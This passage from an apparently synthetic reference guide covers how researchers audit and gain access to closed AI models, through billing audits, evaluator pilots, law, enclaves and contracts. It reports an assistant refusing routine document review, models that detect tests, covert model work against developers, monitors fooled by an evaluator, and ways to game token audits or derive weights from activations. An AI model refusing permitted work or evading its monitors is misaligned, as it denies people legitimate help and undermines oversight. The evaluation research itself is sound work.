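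*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* proposes that auditors judge whether a reported token count is reasonable using only the prompt, the answer and the count. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) introduces one such method, PALACE, which predicts how many reasoning tokens a request should need. PALACE can reveal an unusually high count, but that count may still be accurate, because one model may need 2,000 tokens for a problem that another solves in 500.

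*CoIn* (2025) describes a way for a trusted third-party auditor to check both the number of hidden tokens and whether their content is relevant to the task. At best, the method detected inflated counts in 94.7% of cases in experiments. It requires the provider to cooperate with the auditor.

*Token Inflation* (2026) examines three recent auditing methods, including CoIn and PALACE, and argues that in all three the evidence cannot fully establish what the auditor wants to verify. A provider could make an inflated bill look normal by raising PALACE's predictions, either by rewriting answers, inserting trigger tokens or corrupting the training data it supplies.

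Response time is another rough check on the reported token count. If a service normally produces 65 tokens per second and reports 6,000 hidden tokens after ten seconds, the count implies 600 tokens per second. The provider might have run several lines of reasoning in parallel or used a faster model for that step, so the mismatch doesn't prove the count was inflated. But it is a reason to report a second energy estimate based on a lower token count.

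### Reporting a range

A researcher who publishes an energy estimate for a closed model should give readers enough information to recalculate it:

- the model name, the dates of the test, and the input, cached, visible output and hidden output tokens
- the measurement boundary, such as GPUs only, or also the rest of the server, idle machines and cooling
- the assumed model size, hardware, precision, batch size and PUE, with a source or reason for each
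- the response times, with their spread and any correction for network delay.

She should then recalculate the estimate using the lowest and highest plausible values of each assumption, alone and in combination. Uncertainties can multiply. If the model could be three times larger than she assumed and the energy per parameter four times higher, the true figure could be twelve times her estimate. The resulting range describes scenarios and isn't a 95% confidence interval, because repeating the requests would reduce the random variation in the timings but would not reveal the batch size.

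For the request above, a careful report could estimate GPU energy at 2.85 Wh if two H200s process one uncached request at a time, and at about 1.5 Wh if the input is cached. It should add that batching could make the true figure several times lower, that cooling and the rest of the server would raise it, and that the scaling method gives 0.35 Wh. None of these numbers is a firm upper or lower limit.

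Some comparisons are more reliable than the absolute figures. With 1,000 output tokens, raising the input from 10,000 to 100,000 tokens increases the estimate 3.7-fold under the matched energy formula and 7.3-fold under the scaling formula. Both results support the advice to avoid sending long, unnecessary context. A ranking of two closed models is less reliable because it may depend entirely on their assumed sizes. The researcher should publish it only if the order stays the same across the plausible range of sizes.

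## Routes to deeper access and the rules behind them

Researchers can't get a closed model's activations or its provider's power readings from queries and timing tests. They need the provider's consent or a law that requires the provider to give access. As of late 2026, almost every route depends on consent, and providers give the deepest access only to organisations they choose.

| Route | Who qualifies | What it gives |
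|---|---|---|
| API, with or without research credits | Anyone with an account; credits by application | Black-box access to released models, sometimes with fine-tuning |
| Vetted cybersecurity programme | Organisations whose security work the company approves | Released models with fewer cyber restrictions |
| Government institute | Its staff and contractors | Tests on terms agreed with the developer, often before release |
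| Outside evaluation | Organisations the company selects | Unreleased models, sometimes without safeguards, and some internal documents |
| Embedded evaluation | Named staff of a few organisations | Work inside the company with internal models and records |
| Data request under EU platform law | Researchers vetted by a national regulator | Platform data, but not weights or activations |

### Credits and vetted programmes

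Harrington and Vermeulen surveyed six developers, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, for Mozilla in *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024). Some developers subsidised API use, and many of the APIs allowed sampling and fine-tuning. But researchers often couldn't get access to the base model (the network before its training as an assistant), related models of other sizes, or the filters separately from the model. Leading developers gave no access to training data. The companies decided which researchers got access, so they could favour projects that suited their priorities or posed little commercial threat.

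In 2024 the developers shared nothing about usage trends. Anthropic and OpenAI have since published studies of how people use their assistants, but the companies chose which figures to report.

Credits are still the usual offer to academics. OpenAI's Researcher Access Program has offered up to $1,000 per applicant, Anthropic has given credits for work on safety and alignment, and Google has given academics credits for Gemini. A CHIVE investigation costs $7 to $10 by the earlier estimate, so $1,000 would pay for 100 to 140 of them. Credits make queries cheaper but don't deepen access, because researchers still use the same model versions as paying customers, with the same filters and hidden instructions.

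Companies now also loosen some filters for vetted users. Commenters on Nardo's *Model access for third-parties* (2026) cite OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber and Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program as examples, and one knew of no equivalent for the filters that restrict AI research. Those filters can block harmless work. One commenter, who studies AI strategy at the research group Forethought, reported that Claude Fable regularly refused to help review documents. This evidence is anecdotal and comes from the model's first days in public use, but any refusal can spoil a study.

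### Terms of service and the safe harbour proposal

A researcher with an API account has also agreed to the provider's terms. Besides the ban on building competing models, these terms commonly forbid reverse engineering and bypassing safeguards. To measure how often an assistant will help a landlord forge an eviction notice, for example, a researcher has to request forged notices hundreds of times, which can look to the provider like real attempts at forgery.

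The company can then suspend her account or sue her. Suspension also stops any other project that uses the account, which may deter her more than a lawsuit would. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* notes that companies often explain little about how they enforce their terms and offer no formal appeal. Harrington and Vermeulen likewise found that few developers have an adequate appeals process. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, which reviewed the policies of seven companies, adds that many block the requests that would expose safety problems.

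Security researchers have somewhat better protection. Some companies promise not to pursue people who find a vulnerability and report it under a published policy, but the Knight First Amendment Institute points out that these promises don't cover research on safety and trustworthiness. A researcher who shows that a model gives worse legal advice to women, for example, may not be protected.

Under the legal part of the proposed safe harbour, companies would promise not to sue over good-faith research that follows rules on disclosure. Under the technical part, they would promise not to suspend the accounts of researchers doing it. Because abusers can also claim to be doing research, the proposal would either let independent bodies, such as universities, vet researchers or give suspended researchers a proper appeal. Either option would make black-box studies safer to run, but a safe harbour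 wouldn't give anyone access to activations or training data.

### Government institutes and outside evaluators

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test models under voluntary agreements with developers. An academic can take part by joining their staff or working for them under contract, but the agreements don't give her university access of its own.

Companies also invite private organisations, most prominently METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. For a pilot in February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and non-public information about how the companies used them, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). One METR researcher also worked from inside Anthropic and tried to defeat the software that monitors its AI agents. Acting in place of a model, the researcher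 disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also read the researcher's notes, as they can read a model's reasoning. Sending queries to Claude could not have revealed this, because the monitors aren't part of the model.

METR ran a similar three-week test at OpenAI in the autumn. According to its *Updates*, one METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring.

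Pre-release access used to mean testing a nearly finished model shortly before launch. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the models that broke into Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Models can also detect a test and behave better during it. In May, Apollo Research (2026) gave this as a reason for white-box access, since an evaluator who sees only outputs may mistake that behaviour for the model's usual behaviour.

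Evaluators' access varies from model to model. In the comments on Nardo's post, one person noted that OpenAI had given METR a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without safeguards before the model's release. Another wrote that Apollo did not have access to a version of Fable without the filters on AI research.

### What the law requires

EU law has three separate mechanisms that people easily run together.

Under the AI Act, the European Commission has been able since 2 August 2026 to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. For an evaluation, it can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and appoint independent experts. An academic could therefore see inside a closed model under the Act, but only if the Commission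 appointed her to a case it had opened. The Act also requires providers to keep technical documentation, including energy figures, for the regulator but not for the public.

The Code of Practice of 2025 sets out how providers can show they comply with the Act. Signing is voluntary, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed. The Code calls for "appropriate" access for evaluators. Under its safety chapter, signatories generally give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to their most capable released models, to the models' written reasoning where it exists, and to the versions with the fewest safeguards. They also undertake not to retaliate against evaluators who test and publish within certain rules, which is close to the safe harbour described above. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators and has wide discretion over what counts as "appropriate"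 and "adequate", so it can turn down academics who apply.

Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act gives researchers vetted by a national regulator the right to obtain data from very large online platforms and search engines to study systemic risks in the EU. They need a research affiliation, independence from commercial interests and a secure way to hold the data. Harrington and Vermeulen argue that the article could also cover a model that such a platform builds into its product. On this basis, AlgorithmWatch and AI Forensics asked Microsoft for data about public use of its Copilot assistant, which then ran on GPT-4. Data from a successful request could show what people asked and what Copilot answered, which would help researchers study the product's effects, but it would not include the activations that produced the answers.

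None of the three gives an ordinary academic a right to a closed model's internals.

American state laws mostly require companies to publish and report, not to give researchers access. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect in 2027 and will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The auditors will need to see some internal records,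 but the law doesn't open those records to researchers in general.

### The September offers

After the Hugging Face break-in, the companies offered more than any of these laws required. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to "ongoing, employee-like access" for a team of outside evaluators such as METR. According to the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), the team would check whether Anthropic kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes as well as its finished models. On 12 September Sam Altman made a similar promise for OpenAI. Microsoft's Satya Nadella backed the idea, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (The News International, 2026).

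Six days after Altman's promise, more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, set out their terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The Forum is a coalition of evaluation organisations that includes METR. Its letter asks companies to choose evaluators that they don't own or govern, don't do other significant business with, and don't pay according to the findings. It also asks for several organisations with different expertise, and for protection against lawsuits and loss of funding when the results are unflattering. The two companies' arrangements differ most on the conditions covering what evaluators may see and publish.

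| | The letter | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems and data | The same as senior staff who do comparable risk assessments, except sensitive third-party data | Roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, records and documents for each project |
| Talking to staff | Candid one-on-one conversations with relevant staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff for Apollo; others only after Apollo involves OpenAI |
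| Publication | Time-limited redactions to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security and public safety | No veto; redactions in categories fixed in advance | Redactions of non-public information; Transluce may not publish results on internal-only models |

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October. According to a Ukrainian report on this "employee-level" access (Sizov, 2026), six METR researchers have company laptops and office space. The fixed categories for redaction include customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture details. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

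OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models work covertly against their developers. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will spend six weeks checking OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will analyse model internals.

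Goodfire's project comes closest to the white-box research that academics want, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks it looks like contract work. Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a pilot that gives Transluce staff raw reasoning text, transcripts from earlier training and test runs, and at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment and will report what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Its full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but its findings on the internal model won't be made public.

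Other researchers complained that this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. OpenAI replied, in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomes the voluntary pilots but doesn't think they provide the access Altman pledged. Judging by the published terms, they don't, though they still give assessors deeper access than OpenAI offers any academic.

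Some critics doubt the evaluators themselves. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and quotes METR's admission that some of its people have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds similar ties in the funding and staff careers of the Forum's other members. The Forum has a standard for independence, called AEF-1, but *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) finds that its employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from softening a report in the hope of being invited back. This concern applies whenever a company picks its own evaluators, even if they are academics.

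### What METR saw and the public did not

METR's reviews of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report show most clearly what such access adds. Anthropic published a redacted version of the report and let METR read a fuller one. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, October 2026) assessed the company's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe.

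METR agreed with the claim, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. It put less weight on the safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Part of its doubt came from examples that the public version left out, which led it to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

Jurkovic and colleagues did a light review, working solely from the internal report without the employee-like access announced five days earlier. Anthropic could have redacted their review or stopped its publication but did neither, and it prompted only small changes. METR's publication of such a critical verdict is some evidence against the charge that its ties to Anthropic silence it, though it doesn't show what a more distant reviewer would have written. For its earlier *Review of the Anthropic Summer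 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR had also put questions to Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic had Claude review its risk assessment, and Claude objected that the company had removed from the public report an entire incident that was among the most informative about the model's alignment. Claude argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account, so "the public record is poorer for its absence", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

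In November METR published a deeper study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR had much more non-public data than before, but the public saw less of the evidence behind its conclusions. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, to remove information that could help other developers. METR could state its main conclusions freely and say where redactions mattered. But Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, not just the narrow categories in its October announcement.

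The public report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. The public wording was consistent with that number but hid how close it was to the threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk from the July models was low but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

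Because of the redactions, outside researchers cannot repeat the analysis. Readers have to rely on METR's judgement and its account of what is missing.

### Equal access for insiders and outsiders

Nardo argues that outside researchers should have models as good as those company staff use. The argument is mostly about using models for research, and only partly about studying them. If AI makes researchers much more productive, outsiders with older models will fall behind just when their work matters most.

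Nardo expects public models to trail internal ones by three to six months, and uses projections from the AI Futures Project to show why a constant lag could matter more over time. In June 2028, the best internal model would speed up software research by a factor of 2.8 and a model three months older by a factor of about 2, giving insiders a 1.4-fold advantage. By February 2029, the factors would be 84 and 9, and the advantage would be more than ninefold. Nardo acknowledges that this probably overstates the gap, because outsiders will often do other kinds of work. The projections are also speculative, and the advantage would grow much more slowly if progress were steadier.

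Companies may also widen the gap by keeping their best models internal altogether, which worries Nardo most, or by adding filters that don't apply to staff, charging prices that outsiders can't afford, or withholding fine-tuning. Nardo thinks withholding fine-tuning would matter little for ordinary research, but one commenter replied that fine-tuning and access to internals matter much more to people who study models. This distinction is important for most of the questions in this reference, because a researcher could get the newest model on the same day as staff and still see only text.

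The companies' objections have some merit. Each additional person with access increases the risk of a leak, and Anthropic also cites misuse and commercial secrecy as reasons for keeping some of its safety information private. Attackers target evaluators as well. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its API keys, which was for public models, and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. Hosting evaluators also takes staff time, and Anthropic has said that earlier work with METR needed significant scientific and engineering support. That is a fair reason to limit the number of embedded teams, but a weak reason to refuse an academic an API key to a stable model version.

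*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that evaluators' privacy and security matter as much as the provider's, and that most work on access has neglected them. For example, an evaluator who works on the provider's laptops may reveal her test questions to the provider.

A commenter on Nardo's post suggests that the security problem is more manageable than it looks. Companies already have to guard against their own employees, and will increasingly want internal tools that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. Outsiders could use those tools too. The commenter argues that a company could keep the added risk small by admitting one outsider for every five employees with the same access.

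## Designing and securing an access arrangement

When a provider agrees to give a researcher access to a closed model, the two of them still have to settle what she may do with it, where her code will run, how long she will have access and what she may publish. If these terms are vague, she may discover halfway through the study that the model has changed or that she can't publish her main result. If the provider gives her more access than the study needs, it takes on unnecessary risk.

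### From controlled interfaces to access levels

Structured access began in early 2022 as an idea about preventing misuse. A developer would keep a model on cloud servers instead of releasing it, and let people use it there while restricting what they could do and stopping them from altering or reverse engineering it. Commercial APIs broadly work this way.

In 2023 Bucknall and Trager applied the idea to research, suggesting that an interface could give outsiders "minimal sufficient access", the least that a study needs, while the provider kept the benefits of a closed release. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) separated three things that an arrangement has to cover: access to the model, information about it, and time. They wrote for people who test models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping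 someone build a weapon, and defined three levels, each of which includes everything in the one before.

| | AL1 | AL2 adds | AL3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, raw reasoning text, copies saved during training, a version without safety training, filters on or off | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, choice of sampling method, log-probabilities, the filters' responses | All activations, gradients and scores, fine-tuning towards any objective, the filters themselves |
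| Information | System prompt, available tools, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance, statements about internal tests | Tool configurations, settings used when the model runs, detailed test methods | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts, filter thresholds |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

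Charnock and colleagues call AL1 black-box access, but it goes well beyond an ordinary API account, where an academic who pays for queries usually gets neither the raw reasoning nor a version of the model without safety training. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer AL2 today without much added security risk. They also match the levels to the standards for "appropriate" access in the EU Code of Practice, though they acknowledge that others may read the Code differently.

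A contract that promised only "AL2" would invite a dispute over whether that includes activations. Charnock and colleagues class some activations as grey-box access but leave them out of their list for AL2. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a 2026 report by Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert for the London defence think tank RUSI, includes selected activations in AL2. A researcher who needs activations should therefore name the layers she wants to read.

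### What explanation and efficiency studies need instead

To find out which internal computation makes an assistant favour tenants, a researcher has to read and edit its activations, which only AL3 clearly allows. She doesn't need most of the other access AL3 provides, such as filter thresholds or reports on weapons tests. She also needs the model version to stay available until others have repeated the experiment, and none of the three lists includes this.

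The levels are even less suited to energy research. An evaluator with AL3 could read every activation and still not know how much electricity an answer took, because no level includes power readings, batch sizes or machine time. Hurel and colleagues list "power and cooling specifications" among the things an evaluator might see, but these give only the power that equipment is designed to draw, and the researcher needs measurements of actual use.

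Deeper access can partly make up for a short study. Suppose a researcher wants to estimate how often a model answers "yes", with a standard error of 2 percentage points. If the true rate is 70%, she needs 0.7 × 0.3/0.02² = 525 answers. If the model answers in one word, its log-probabilities give that rate in a single query. This doesn't work if the model reasons first, because the probability then depends on the reasoning it happened to write. She would still have to sample many times.

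### The cost of a short visit

The UK AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had a week or less to test Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release in 2025, according to Charnock and colleagues. Under the Code of Practice, 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations. With three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find obvious faults, but they usually can't design a new test, adapt an old one or repeat a failed run.

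Apollo found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely deceived, but worried that the model might have recognised the tests or remembered similar ones. New experiments could have helped distinguish these explanations from real honesty, but a week leaves little time to run them. Charnock and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's full test reports and transcripts could also have helped, so more time alone might not have been enough.

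Long evaluations take up the provider's staff time and can delay a release. The developer may also change the model during the evaluation, so that the evaluators test something different from what customers get. Studying a released and frozen version avoids both the delay and the mismatch.

### An interface that returns chosen internals

The simplest technical arrangement is an API with extra fields. The researcher sends a prompt and specifies the layer and token positions whose activations she wants to read. The server checks her permissions, runs the model and returns the answer and those activations. It could also add numbers she supplies to those activations and return the changed answer.

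The weights stay on the provider's machines, but activations can reveal some of them. Many steps in a network multiply a list of activations x by a table of weights W to produce y = Wx. Each token gives a researcher who can read both x and y one equation for each row of W. If x has 8,192 numbers, 8,192 tokens with independent activations determine the whole table, apart from rounding errors, and one long document could supply that many tokens.

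A provider can make it much harder to work out a model's weights from its activations by returning only the activations between layers, because each layer contains several steps that aren't simple multiplications. It can also limit the number of tokens or return only a calculated result, such as a classifier's score. Providing this access mainly takes engineering work, since software built to serve customers quickly normally discards activations as it runs.

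Companies have offered parts of this on commercial models. Charnock and colleagues cite log-probabilities, sampling controls, fine-tuning, and filter scores that OpenAI and Anthropic gave to the British and American government institutes. But as of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Goodfire's later project at OpenAI examines internals, but OpenAI chose Goodfire for it and has not opened such an interface to researchers in general.

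### Running the researcher's code beside the weights

An interface offers only the operations that its designers thought of. With remote execution, the researcher writes her own experiment and sends it to the machines that hold the model. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, describe the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), an American research service that does this for open-weight models:

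1. The researcher writes ordinary Python code with a library called NNsight. The code names points in the network, states what to read or change there, and marks the results she wants to keep. Nothing runs yet.
2. NNsight converts the code into a graph, which lists the operations and how they connect, and sends it to NDIF.
3. Machines that have already loaded the model run it and insert her operations at the points she named.
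4. They send back only the results she marked.

In one example, raising the activations of three neurons in a Llama model made it write "lie" instead of "truth". The same code runs on the researcher's own computer or, with one added setting, remotely.

Many researchers can share one copy of the model because the graph inserts temporary operations and leaves the original unchanged. Anthropic's internal tool, Garçon, lets staff run any code, which makes sharing unsafe, so each user needs a separate, expensive copy. Sharing a copy also saves loading time. In tests on models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters, using NDIF was faster than loading a new copy for models with about 3 billion parameters or more.

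Remote execution also reduces how much data has to leave the provider. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored in two bytes each, has 140 gigabytes of weights. If it has 80 layers and 8,192 two-byte activations per token between layers, each token produces 1.3 megabytes of these activations. Saving all of them for 400 prompts of 1,000 tokens would take about 524 gigabytes, nearly four times the size of the weights. If the researcher needs only the last token of each prompt, she can save half a gigabyte. The provider could then cap her downloads at one gigabyte, less than 1% of the size of the weights. The activations from 400 tokens would also be far too few to solve for a table of weights with 8,192 columns.

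A European version, eDIF, ran a pilot in May and June 2025 at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, report that 16 researchers used it, with more than 700 requests on the busiest day. The three main models together needed all eight of the server's GPUs, and the largest, with 70 billion parameters, needed five. Models sometimes froze, and downloading activations could take up to 30 minutes. Few users gave feedback, but about half of those who did estimated that eDIF saved them 10% to 30% of their time.

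Neither service hosts a closed model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues say companies could adopt the technology without giving up their weights, but they would have to adapt it. NDIF users first download a version of the model that has no weights but shows its layers and their sizes. A provider that keeps its architecture secret would have to hide these details behind neutral labels, and even then the size of the results could reveal the model's width. The provider would also have to stop users from saving the weights as results.

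Researchers can send code to training data in a similar way. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes PySyft, a free library developed by the nonprofit OpenMined that lets a researcher remotely propose questions to a private system. EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI lab, worked with OpenMined to show that outsiders could use PySyft to investigate a language model's unpublished training data. A researcher who suspects that an assistant invents tenancy law because its training data contained little on the subject could count the relevant documents this way without receiving them.

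### Supervised work on site

Remote methods work poorly when the researcher doesn't know in advance which records she needs. On site, she can read a document, ask the engineer who wrote it what it means and follow up on the answer. The provider typically screens her, has her sign a confidentiality agreement and gives her a monitored laptop with an account that expires. She can't copy files out herself, and staff check what she takes away.

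METR's work at Anthropic and the OpenAI pilots show that this is practical with frontier models. *Frontier AI Auditing* compares it to the "clean teams" that companies use in mergers, whose members see confidential information but stay out of decisions where it could create a conflict of interest. But monitoring doesn't stop people from remembering what they see, and Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work with several developers could unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. The laptop may also reveal the researcher's tests to the provider.

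The main expense is skilled labour. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimates, with very high uncertainty, that a limited audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and that a deeper one lasting several months costs $1 million or more. Those figures cover whole audits of a company's safety claims. A study of one question should cost far less, but the provider would still have to assign staff to host it.

### Secure enclaves

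A secure enclave is the trusted execution environment described earlier, which can prove what software a machine is running. It can also keep the provider's weights and the evaluator's prompts secret from each other:

1. Both sides inspect and approve the program that will run.
2. The chip signs a code that identifies the program, and each side checks it.
3. The provider sends encrypted weights and the evaluator sends encrypted prompts. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
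4. The program runs the model on the prompts and releases only the results that both sides agreed to.

In August 2026 Google announced the first double-blind test of a proprietary model from a leading developer. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) reports that the evaluators couldn't see the Gemini weights and Google couldn't see the test prompts. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unreleased prompts from the benchmark organisation MLCommons, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute then tested it with its own prompts.

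This was a large step from an earlier trial, described in OpenMined's *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, in which Anthropic and the British institute used GPT-2 as a stand-in. GPT-2 is an open model and the test questions were public, so neither side had a secret to protect. The newer pilot still doesn't show that the method would work at the scale of Google's largest models, because Flash-Lite is one of its small, cheap ones.

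The pilot also gave the evaluators only black-box access. An enclave could run code that reads activations, but the provider would have to approve that code, and a program that returns too much leaks information no matter how secure the chip is. The evaluators ran their prompts on Google's own cloud, so they relied on the chip to keep Google out.

Enclaves slow the work somewhat, and Charnock and colleagues add that all parties must be online at the same time. The US standards agency NIST is working with OpenMined on evaluations of this kind and plans to use the results in voluntary standards.

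### Security risks and remedies

Hurel and colleagues offer the most detailed guide to what can go wrong. They developed their framework through three workshops between October and December 2025, consulted 39 experts in all, and published it in May 2026 with Google's support. They rate how much each type of access contributes to seven security risks and to the use of a model for real-world harm. The table shows the high ratings for the types of access most relevant to research, with some of the proposed remedies.

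| Access | Rated high for | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| Sending queries | Bypassing safeguards | A limited testing period and agreed rules for reporting a bypass |
| Reading internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Enclaves, machines that block downloads, session logs, staff screening |
| Changing internals | Lasting manipulation, bypassing safeguards, harmful use, access that outlasts the study | Isolated fine-tuning, automatic expiry of accounts |
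| Training data | Rebuilding the model's capabilities, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, methods that hide individual records |
| Machines that run the model | Stolen logins, access that outlasts the study | Hardware security keys, minimal permissions, automatic expiry |

These are expert judgements, which Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Few of their examples involve outside research. In the most relevant one, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and the complete weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. This leak is a strong reason to keep weights on the provider's machines, but it provides little evidence about the danger of letting researchers read activations remotely.

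A provider can let researchers edit activations for a single request and still forbid any change to the weights. The framework puts both in its riskiest class of access, but an edit that lasts for one request does not affect later users. The framework also rates access to serving machines as high-risk, because someone with an account could lose the password or keep the access. Those risks do not apply to an energy researcher if the provider exports the readings to her, because she then needs no account.

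To prevent distillation, Hurel and colleagues recommend a strict ban on "distillation-style" recording of data during an evaluation. This could make an explanation study impossible, because a researcher who compares hundreds of thousands of answers has to record them. The contract should state how many answers she may keep and forbid her to train a competing model on them.

### The terms of the agreement

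The agreement should start with the research question, because the question determines which permissions the researcher needs. A narrow scope helps both sides by limiting risk and speeding up approval. But *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that narrow scopes can let a company technically keep its promise while leaving important risks unexamined. The agreement can address this by letting the researcher request more access when she finds something unexpected, and by setting a deadline for the company's reply.

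Permissions should specify which layers a researcher may read, whether she may edit activations, whether she may fine-tune the model, and what she may download. They should also specify whether the provider's filters and system prompt are on.

**The frozen version** has to cover the whole service as well as the weights. For an explanation study, the provider should keep it available for some time after publication so that others can check the result. A study of everyday energy use needs a dated list of changes instead of a frozen version, because the ordinary service changes all the time.

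The access period should start on the day all the permissions work, since a four-week study can lose a week to broken logins. Time lost to outages should be added to the end. A second, shorter period after peer review would let the researcher run the extra experiments that reviewers often request.

The researcher can calculate the computing budget before she signs the access agreement. If she has 200 contracts, each in a tenant's and a landlord's version, and wants 30 answers for each version, she needs 12,000 answers. Testing 20 edits to the model's activations, plus the unedited model, raises the total to 252,000 answers. At 1,000 input and 500 output tokens per answer, and $5 and $25 per million tokens, the bill would be $4,410. Failed runs could double it, and edited runs may cost the provider more than ordinary ones.

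Logging an evaluator's sessions helps security but can compromise the evaluator's independence. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to record and review sessions, while *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies promise not to view, keep or train on an evaluator's tests without consent. A workable compromise is to record who connected, which operations they ran and how much data they took, but not the prompts. If the provider suspects abuse, an agreed third party could read the rest.

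The confidentiality terms should protect both sides and list what is secret, instead of covering everything the researcher sees. Providers often want her to destroy the data when the project ends, but then nobody can check her work. She could keep her code, prompts and summary results while the provider stores the raw activations for a fixed period.

A researcher's right to publish should not depend on the result. The provider can have a few weeks to correct factual errors and request redactions in categories listed in the agreement. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends putting the company's objections on record, so that readers can see how the auditor answered them. The researcher should also be free to say where she redacted material and whether this affects her conclusion.

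*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes clear steps for escalating disputes and an independent mediator, so that an argument over access doesn't delay the work. It also proposes that auditors draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do, when a company refuses access without good reason. That rule suits an audit of a company's promises better than a scientific study, because a refusal to show a layer is not evidence about what the layer computes. A researcher who is refused access should report the refusal and narrow her claim.

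### Keeping the researcher independent

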